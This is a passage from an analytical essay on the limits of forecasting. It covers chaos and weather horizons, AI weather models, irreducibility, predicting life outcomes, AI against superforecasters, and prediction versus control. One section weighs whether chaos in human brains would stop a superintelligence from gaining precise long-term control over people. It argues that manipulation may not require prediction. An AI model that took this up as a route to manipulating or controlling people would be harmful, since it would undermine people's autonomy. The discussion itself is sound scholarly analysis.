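Suppose Δ is the error a forecaster would make by always predicting the long-run average. Then T is the predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than that average.

Long forecasts require very accurate measurements because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. The error doubles in a time of (ln 2)/λ, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. So measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the horizon by only about ten doubling times.

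Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 °C, the error doubles every three days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 3.2 °C. The forecast would last five doublings, or 15 days. With thermometers a thousand times more accurate, it would last 45 days. For it to last a year, the starting error would have to be less than 10⁻³⁶ °C. A superintelligence might reduce the starting error without new thermometers by analysing the existing observations better, but halving the error would add only three days.

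Some chaotic systems can be predicted far ahead. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but the astronomer Jacques Laskar's 1989 estimate implies that an error in predicting them takes about 3.5 million years to double.

### Why shrinking the error may not be enough

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that, contrary to the formula, shrinking the starting error cannot extend the forecast horizon of the atmosphere indefinitely. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Errors in the eddies eventually spoil the forecast of the clouds, and then errors in the clouds spoil the forecast of the whole system.

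*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) points out that in turbulent air the formula holds only while the error is smaller than the weakest eddies. Because those eddies change extremely fast, so do errors in predicting them. For a wind of 10 metres per second that creates turbulence about a kilometre across, the paper's equations imply that the tiniest errors nearly triple every 3 milliseconds. Measuring the weakest eddies a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast of them by about 20 milliseconds.

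For larger eddies, Lorenz's argument replaces the single growth rate with a series of steps. In each step, errors in eddies of one size spoil the forecast of eddies twice as large. He assumed that the time this takes is proportional to the time the eddies take to turn over, which in ordinary turbulence grows as their size to the power 2/3. Halving the size therefore multiplies the length of the step by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the longest step takes a time τ, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies will spoil the forecast of the largest ones after

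τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ

There are infinitely many steps, but they take a finite time in total. Suppose the largest weather systems are 1,000 kilometres across, the longest step takes five days, and a forecaster starts with perfect knowledge of everything above a certain size.

| Largest eddies with errors at the start | Days until the forecast of the largest systems fails |
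|---|---|
| 500 km | 5.0 |
| 250 km | 8.1 |
| 125 km | 10.1 |
| 1 km | 13.4 |
| 1 m | 13.5 |

Measuring the atmosphere at a scale of 250 kilometres instead of 500 extends the forecast by about three days. Going from 1 kilometre to 1 metre, which would take a vast number of instruments throughout it, adds about three hours. The biggest eddies account for most of the total forecast time, as *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* also notes. Palmer uses a simpler version in which each refinement adds half as much time as the one before, so a model good for seven days could never reach more than 14. Lorenz used his own model to estimate that individual cumulus clouds can be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

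If the starting error were zero, the forecast could in principle stay accurate forever, because the equations are deterministic. Laplace's hypothetical intelligence could make such a forecast because it would know the exact state of the atmosphere, but anyone who has to measure the atmosphere starts with some error.

Lorenz's argument is not a proof. Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, impose a finite horizon. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it uses an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for a "5/3" energy spectrum. This spectrum is one way of dividing energy between large and small eddies. The division matters because errors spread from small eddies to larger ones in steps, and the steps get shorter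 at smaller scales only if small eddies have enough energy. If energy falls steeply enough as eddies get smaller, every step takes equally long and the total time has no limit.

In practice, starting errors in the largest weather patterns may often limit regional forecasts more than small eddies do. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest this after studying groups of forecasts whose starting errors were greatest in those patterns. If they are right, better observations of the large patterns would still help.

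Lorenz asked in 1972 whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Several scientists argue in *Butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer in Physics Today, that it could not, because friction between molecules damps out such a tiny disturbance. But this wouldn't make long forecasts possible, because the random motion of molecules also disturbs the smallest eddies, and Valadão and colleagues note that this noise affects the predictability of large ones.

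The forecast horizon also varies from day to day. Meteorologists typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the forecasts stay close together, the weather is in a predictable phase. If they spread out, meteorologists can still estimate the probability of a storm. According to Palmer, aid agencies now send food and medicine ahead of a possible disaster once that probability passes a threshold.

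### What AI weather models have changed

Most AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They take the current state of the atmosphere, predict its state some hours later, and repeat this to forecast further ahead. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models outperform the best physics-based ones on a wide range of common measures, and that leading forecasting centres are adopting them. The AI models are less reliable for extremes unlike anything in their training data. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that they outperform physics-based models in forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

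These gains all fall within the traditional two-week horizon. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, claim to have gone well past it. They used Google DeepMind's GraphCast model to forecast past weather. After each run, they compared the forecast with the reanalysis, calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error, and ran the model again. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%. For 61 of those times, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts of large-scale patterns were useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days and still significantly better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days.

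Vonich and Hakim regard this as proof that, with the right starting conditions, a model can follow the real weather for a month. They acknowledge that they cannot find such conditions in real time. Their procedure requires data on the weather it is supposed to forecast, and all 27.5 days of useful skill fall within the 32 days of data it was given.

When the forecasts were adjusted to fit only the first 14 days, their error started growing at its usual rate after day 14 and caught up with the error of the unadjusted forecasts near day 30. An ordinary forecast started on day 14 would do about the same. So the experiment is compatible with a horizon of roughly two weeks after the last data used.

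Because the starting conditions were adjusted with hindsight, the adjustments could also compensate for flaws in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim checked this by running a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted conditions. Four days ahead, the adjustments cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data, which may explain part of the gap.

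Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts by a similar amount. The weather record alone was not enough to tell whether the starting conditions or the model had been wrong. The same non-uniqueness makes the rock under InSight hard to identify. When Vonich and Hakim kept only the changes to the starting conditions that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the gap between the two models' improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%. The remaining changes are more likely to be real corrections to the estimated state of the atmosphere.

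AI models may also not reproduce the error growth behind Lorenz's horizon. In an experiment that Palmer describes, Tobias Selz and George Craig made the starting errors a thousand times smaller than usual. The errors then grew very fast in physics-based models, but the small-scale errors did not grow in the AI model Pangu-Weather. A model without this growth may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

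Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts from one starting state. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single starting date. Also, at a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the models began with errors already about as large as they could get. The fourth, NeuralGCM, began with much smaller errors, but they didn't grow as expected.

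Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI models show no butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. A model trained on the full data showed rapid error growth, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. They conclude that AI models learn the average effect of small motions without inheriting their errors.

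The team also compared versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less convincing because the hourly version reuses its own output 24 times as often, which gives its errors more chances to build up.

In the same study, AI models could also run the weather backwards. A model trained on reanalysis data usefully reconstructed the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a forecast. Physics-based models fail when run backwards because processes such as friction smooth out small differences over time, and reversing those processes makes small errors grow rapidly. The AI models avoid this for a while because they have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

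That smoothness may help in forecasting large weather patterns, but the real atmosphere is less smooth than the model. Small eddies that the model ignores could still change next month's storms.

### When there is no shortcut

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody knows the starting state exactly. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has described another limit that applies even if a forecaster knows the starting state and the rules perfectly. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its result with much less effort than running it step by step.

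Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row. This rule has a shortcut that replaces more than a million cell updates with one comparison. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start.

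Rule 30 is nearly as simple. A cell turns black if its left neighbour was black, or if the cell itself or its right neighbour was, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a middle column that looks random. Wolfram knew of no comparable shortcut for computing this column, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding its nth cell always takes at least about n steps of computation.

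In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some computations have no drastic shortcut. A computer can do them in a given time but not in much less. Matthew Cook later proved that Rule 110, a cellular automaton, can run any computer program. The halting problem therefore applies to it, so no general method can determine whether a given pattern will ever appear, though Rule 110 may still be easy to predict from many starting rows.

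Wolfram goes much further in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, proposing that almost every process that isn't obviously simple can carry out equally sophisticated computations. He infers that irreducibility is common in nature, including in the weather and the brain. The proposal is a conjecture that would be hard to prove because "obviously simple" has no exact definition.

A fast enough computer can predict even an irreducible process. Someone could forecast the output of an old, slow computer by running the same program on a new one. This won't work for the atmosphere, which contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules, far too many for any computer to follow. But forecasters rarely need that much detail. Weather models give good forecasts for a week without tracking individual molecules, and Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems usually have some features that are easier to predict.

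### Where a superintelligence would do little better

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to question whether a superintelligence would have "ample headroom" above humans at every task. There is little headroom in tic-tac-toe, because people already play it almost perfectly. There may also be little headroom in a task so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Heninger and Johnson argue that forecasting a chaotic system is often that hard. Every instrument has limited precision, and even a perfect one would leave some quantum uncertainty about atoms. Chaos can magnify this uncertainty until it affects things people can see.

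The weather fits Heninger and Johnson's argument well. They say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. The limit depends on what counts as useful, since an average of many forecasts retains some skill for about 23 days. If these figures are right, a superintelligence could beat today's meteorologists by days or perhaps a couple of weeks, but not by months.

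Beyond the horizon, statistics may still be predictable. Nobody can say whether it will snow in Oslo on a particular day five years from now, but January there will almost certainly be colder than July. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems even the statistics can't be predicted. In a non-stationary system, the statistics change unpredictably. A multistable system can settle into several different long-run patterns, and a small error about its starting state can lead a forecaster to expect the wrong one. Some regularities may still hold in these systems, such as how energy is distributed between large and small eddies in a turbulent fluid, and a superintelligence might find others that people have missed.

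Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in living sense organs can all behave chaotically, though they don't always. It is unclear whether chaos in the brain magnifies atomic uncertainty until it changes what a person does, or whether some more stable level of organisation prevents this. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which might make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over people.

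That conclusion needs more than chaotic neurons. A person's exact words may be impossible to predict while their broad response to a threat or a bribe is easy to guess. Con artists manage with much less than a simulation of their victim's brain. (Whether someone can steer a chaotic system by watching it and correcting is a separate question.)

We can also infer very little about other tasks from the limit on weather forecasts. A system that did the work of a million expert engineers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a human, would be no better at predicting the weather on a given day next year, but it would still be far more capable than any engineering company. Heninger and Johnson themselves say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room for improvement. Their argument applies only to tasks that depend on details that chaos makes unpredictable, and they haven't shown that manipulating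 people is one of them.

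## How well can AI forecast human lives and public events?

Chaos in neurons is poor evidence about how predictable people are. A more direct test is to forecast what people will do and compare the forecasts with what happened. Researchers have done this for school grades, births and deaths, and public events such as elections. Most of these forecasts are probabilities, so researchers first need a way to score them.

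### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Her record over many forecasts is more revealing. She is well calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

Good calibration can be nearly useless. Suppose 30% of the pupils in a school will fail maths. Someone who says 30% for every pupil has perfect calibration but can't tell the school whom to help. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, takes this into account:

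B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster who says 30% for every pupil scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A second forecaster correctly sorts the pupils into two equal halves, saying 10% will fail in the first and 50% in the second. She scores 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.17. A third makes the same split but says 0% for the first half and 100% for the second. He scores 0.30, because his overconfidence adds more error than the sorting removed.

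Many studies of human lives instead use R², which compares a forecast's squared error with that of always predicting the average. The second forecaster's R² is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 0.19. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives an R² of 0.

The second forecaster's remaining error of 0.17 can have two causes. Her data may lack existing information that would separate the pupils further, such as one pupil's poor eyesight. Or the outcome may depend on something that hasn't happened yet, such as an illness next spring. An eye test today would help with the first problem. She would have to wait to learn about the illness, unless she had the knowledge of Laplace's intelligence, which could foresee it.

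The forecaster who said 30% for everyone made a further error of 0.04 if his data would have let him sort the pupils. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call this part learning error and the rest irreducible error:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. A better reasoner can reduce only the learning error. Despite its name, irreducible error can fall, but only if someone collects different data or changes the question.

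### Sunstein's argument

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, thinks much of the error in forecasts about people will remain however good AI becomes. In *The AI Calculation Debate*, Sunstein (2024) says no AI could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data, not randomness. A huge number of factors affect such outcomes, and people influence one another in ways that are very hard to anticipate. Friedrich Hayek had made a similar argument against central planning. In *Imperfect Oracle*, Sunstein (2025) is more positive about AI's judgment. He thinks it can avoid human biases and the inconsistency he calls noise, but still cannot always predict accurately.

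Liberties' *What AI Cannot Do, Not Now, Not Ever* uses a coin flip as its simplest example, and accepts that someone who knew everything relevant could predict how the coin will land. But what an AI could know depends on when it has to answer. Before the flip, it would have to foresee exactly how the flipper's thumb will move. Once the coin is in the air, a fast enough camera might measure its speed and spin, and a computer might work out the result before it lands.

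Predictions of revolutions and hit songs also depend on what information exists at the time. Harvard Law School reports that Sunstein, in a talk on his book, said nobody could generally know how much enthusiasm there was for Obama or Donald Trump because it was inside people's heads. Some of that information already existed, and better polls might have revealed part of it. His musical example is Connie Converse, a singer who was almost unknown when she disappeared in 1974. In 2023 one of her songs happened to be played on New York radio, which led a student to find her brother, and then to a reissue of her music and an article in *The New York Times*. Data about her songs in 1974 could not have included that broadcast.

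According to *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* in The Regulatory Review, Sunstein concedes that a powerful AI with rich data might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system. He expects some of these ranges to narrow as AI improves, but others to stay too wide to be of much use.

This concession matters because a forecast can be valuable without being certain. Suppose an AI in 2006 had given Obama a 10% chance of becoming president when everyone else gave him 1%. It would not have predicted his election, but anyone betting on its forecast would have done very well. Sunstein's examples show that certainty was out of reach, but not how much a forecast could have improved on the base rate. Studies of life outcomes try to measure that improvement.

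### Six outcomes at age 15

Sunstein relies on the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used data from a study that followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables collected between birth and age 9, such as family income, test results and teachers' reports. From these, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, a measure of perseverance, and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The organisers showed the teams the outcomes for 2,121 families and scored their predictions on other families.

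*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the results sobering because every model performed poorly. The best R² for grades was 0.19, and the best entries only modestly outperformed a model that used four variables chosen by an expert.

The Regulatory Review quotes Sunstein as calling this "only slightly better" than chance, which understates the result for grades. An R² of 0.19 is equivalent to sorting the pupils in the maths example into two halves, one with a 10% risk of failing and the other with a 50% risk. If the school could tutor only half its pupils, it could use that split to reach five in six of those who were going to fail. The split would still be a very poor basis for telling a particular child that she will fail.

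Lundberg and colleagues investigated why the grade predictions were inaccurate. They interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The main interviewer in each case was not told the predicted or actual grades, so that they would not lead the family.

A boy the researchers call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended school online and had moved that term from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother made him move back upstairs, and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died and her mother became depressed. Both changes came after age 9, so they could not have been in the data.

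Other errors came from the survey. Hennessey had a predicted average of 2.71 and reported 1.25. At age 9 she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described a mother who ignored her when she needed help and sometimes threw her out of the house. Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. When she was small, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. The survey had not measured that kind of support.

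A better questionnaire might have helped with Hennessey and Lola, but the team found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall. We also can't tell from the interviews how much each cause contributed to the total error. Explanations are easier to find once the grades are known, and a parent's death can seem to explain low grades even though many children who lose a parent keep their grades up.

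The predictions probably also had a good deal of learning error. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, they would allow 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. With only 2,121 examples, a program can't learn what most combinations mean. A superintelligence that already understood children and schools might need fewer examples, so we can't infer from the Challenge how well it would do with the same data.

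### Hundreds of outcomes, millions of people

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the organisers had just picked six difficult outcomes. The researchers used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

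The most predictable outcomes included whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). The child's sex and height at age 9 were enough to predict height nearly as well as the best of the thousands of models. For the typical outcome, the whole procedure improved R² by only 0.01 over a model with a single variable.

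Measures that combined several answers were somewhat easier to predict, with a median of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this because chance influences on individual answers tend to cancel out in a combined score.

The study is strong evidence that an ordinary program could not find a hidden pattern in these data by brute force. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because all the models were standard and learned from a small sample. Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer methods, some of which start with knowledge learned from other data.

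Life2vec, a Danish project, learned from national records on far more people, over six million. It treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. According to *ASCENDgpt* (2025), it scored 0.41 at predicting early death, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A more recent system turned the histories of about 65,000 people into plain sentences and trained an existing language model on them. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that this system outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks, though it could still be wrong about many people. The result suggests that a language model's general knowledge can make up for some of the missing examples.

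*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative test so far, a challenge in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All the predictor variables dated from 2020 or earlier. Some teams trained on official records of about four million people, and others on a detailed survey with known outcomes for only 987 people.

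The organisers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who have a child. A perfect model would score 1.

| Prediction | F1, official records | F1, survey |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model with age, partner, children and similar facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Model using only people's stated plans for children | – | 0.64 |
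| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The best model using official records found 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of those it predicted would have one did not. A version of life2vec and a language model trained on the records each scored 0.57, slightly below an older kind of model based on decision trees. Adding people beyond the first 100,000 or so made little difference.

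The survey's advantage is smaller than it looks in the table, because a larger share of the people surveyed had children, and that makes a high F1 easier to get. After the team corrected for this, the best survey model still scored 0.63, slightly above the 0.59 from the official records. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they planned to have a child. Sunstein is right that important information is often inside people's heads, but researchers could get some of it here by asking.

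To estimate the best possible accuracy in predicting births, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone's age, partner and plans were known and nobody changed their plans. They left only conception, miscarriage and failed contraception to chance. Even a model given all the other information made mistakes, because one couple may conceive in the first month of trying and an identical couple only in the third year.

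That ceiling is an estimate. Some of what is random in the simulation might be predictable with better biological data. But the simulation leaves out break-ups, lost jobs and changes of mind, and Sivak and colleagues think it probably makes births look more predictable than they are. A better AI could therefore close only part of the gap between 0.76 and the ceiling.

### AI against expert forecasters

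Forecasting public events is different because forecasters can read the news about each case and update their probabilities. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI model was still less accurate than superforecasters, people with exceptional records at forecasting. The model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The scores come from ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test, which asks for probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters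 in late 2026.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank higher than the superforecasters, though only slightly, on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, while the rest of ForecastBench uses questions generated from data such as share prices.

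The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. It admits that the estimate becomes less reliable with time and plans a new human round. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the comparison, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being measured against superforecasters' past performance.

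On market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which is itself a good forecast. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A program that copied the price could therefore score as well as an expert, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgment.

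A tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus in early 2026 avoids both problems, because ten professionals answered the same 99 questions as the bots, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The combined forecast of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points below that of the professionals, a gap that could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. But nine of the ten professionals each still beat every individual bot.

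On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes. AI systems also came second and fifth. The questions included whether a US state would restrict data centre construction and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

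Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans has not failed yet. The best evidence so far shows AI roughly level with them on questions of many kinds, not just geopolitics. But the gap shrank from 20 points to about one in roughly a year, and it would be surprising if that trend stopped there.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* credits AI's catching up with human forecasters mainly to its speed at research, which fits the argument about missing data. One system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. For another question, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The information was already public, but few human forecasters would have had time to find it.

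### Better than people, but far from certain

An algorithm can outperform experts just by making somewhat fewer mistakes than they do. In a talk, Sunstein cited a study in which only 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm at bail decisions. The algorithm may have used defendants' records more consistently than most judges do, which would not mean it could tell which defendants will return to court.

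The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.081 is what a well-calibrated forecaster would get by always being 91% sure of one answer. The score depends heavily on how easy the questions are, since anyone can score well on a question such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Some of the numbers are guesses. People disagree about how much of the gap between 35 and 100 anyone could ever close.

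Daniel Reeves thinks AI may be able to forecast very little beyond what simple statistical models can. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat such models by only about 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office takings. If the traders' combined knowledge added so little, perhaps the rest was chance. Alexander replies that sports leagues work to keep results uncertain, for example by capping team salaries. On Metaculus questions, professionals improve on the base rate by about three times as much as the markets improved on a coin flip in sports.

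Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best humans. He gets possible limits of 56 and 65 on his scale by assuming that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as earlier advances in forecasting improved on what came before. These figures rest on analogy rather than measurement. Nobody has simulated world politics the way Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, so there is no comparable estimate of the limit.

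### Months, years and "what if"

Nearly all this evidence concerns the near future. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in the Hindustan Times article, superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So skill can extend a forecast by months, but the study doesn't show that it can extend one by decades.

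Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI on questions about years ahead, though competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Researchers could test it sooner by giving an AI no information after some past date and asking it to forecast the decades that followed. But later knowledge is hard to keep out, and some leaked into talkie's training data.

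Forecasts of AI itself have been poor. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. One such miss would prove little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, although some experts think they reflect a single mistake about the speed of AI, repeated across many questions.

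AI systems have also had trouble with conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Even a correct answer could mislead a government choosing a policy. For example, if a bad economy leads voters to elect the Democrats and then continues, a Democratic win will be followed by a bad economy that the Democrats didn't cause.

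Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether AI can tell the difference. They can reload a saved game, change one decision, and replay it many times to see what that decision causes.

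## Does controlling an outcome require predicting it?

Astronomers can forecast an eclipse decades ahead to within a minute, but nobody can change when it happens. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C all winter, although nobody can predict two months ahead when a cold front will arrive or someone will leave a window open.

The last step in the argument from Mars to human affairs is the inference from limited forecasting to limited control. If control is possible without long-range forecasts, that inference fails, at least as a general rule.

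### Seeing and doing

Nobody can move an eclipse because nobody can push the moon hard enough. A forecaster may also lack control because she doesn't know what her own actions would do. A low barometer reading is a good sign that a storm is coming, but forcing the needle up won't keep the storm away, because air pressure affects both the reading and the storm (Woodward 2007). Boston Review's *The Book of Why*, a review of a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, has a similar example. Fleas leave a feverish body for a healthier one, so having fleas is a sign of health, but putting fleas on a patient won't cure a fever.

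The difference between seeing and doing can be large. Suppose a hidden cause is on or off with equal probability, and two visible quantities, X and Y, each copy it correctly 95% of the time, independently of each other. If X is on, Y is probably on too, because the two agree whenever both copy correctly or both make a mistake:

P(Y on | X on) = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

Now suppose someone switches X on by hand. X then says nothing about the hidden cause, and Y still depends only on that cause:

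P(Y on | do(X on)) = 0.5

The "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention, which means setting a variable rather than observing it. A forecaster can reasonably predict Y when X comes on by itself, but switching X on would not help produce Y.

In a second imaginary world there is no hidden cause. X comes on half the time, and Y copies X directly with 90.5% accuracy. Switching X on in this world turns Y on 90.5% of the time, but the records would look just like those from the first world, and collecting more of them wouldn't show which world they came from. Gravity surveys had the same problem with buried rock, but here the uncertainty is about the result of an action.

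Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, distinguish questions about seeing (what does a symptom tell us about a disease?), doing (will aspirin cure my headache?) and imagining (was it the aspirin that cured it?). They prove that data that answer questions of one kind almost always leave questions of the later kinds open, and neither more computing nor more data of the same kind helps. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) adds that even a tiny intervention can produce results that differ from the observed pattern by any amount. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a version of the problem without probabilities, in which two deterministic models fit the same observations but predict different results from an intervention.

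One way to tell the two worlds apart is to experiment. If someone set X by coin flip 20 times, Y would match it about 10 times in the first world and about 18 times in the second. Another way is to know the mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that when scientists know it, as they often do in physics, they can calculate what an action will do. For example, someone who understands how a barometer works knows without testing that moving its needle won't stop a storm.

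A superintelligence could do both, and it would start with more than passive records, because the text it learned from would include reports of many experiments. But few of those experiments would help it predict the effects of an action nobody has tried, and it might not be able to work out those effects from the mechanisms it knew.

### Holding an unstable system steady

Control can also succeed where forecasting fails. Suppose a quantity x, such as the difference between a tank's temperature and its target, changes at each step by the rule

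x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + noise

Here u(t) is the controller's push, and the noise is a new random amount with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1. Because of the factor 1.2, any deviation grows by 20% at each step. If x starts at zero and nobody intervenes, its spread after 20 steps is

√(1 + 1.2² + 1.2⁴ + … + 1.2³⁸) ≈ 58

or 58 times the noise in a single step.

Open-loop control, which follows a plan fixed in advance without further measurements, can't reduce this spread. The spread comes from noise that hasn't happened yet when the plan is made, so a fixed series of pushes would only shift the average, which is already zero. A superintelligence that knew the rule perfectly but had to choose all 20 pushes at the start could do no better than leave the tank alone.

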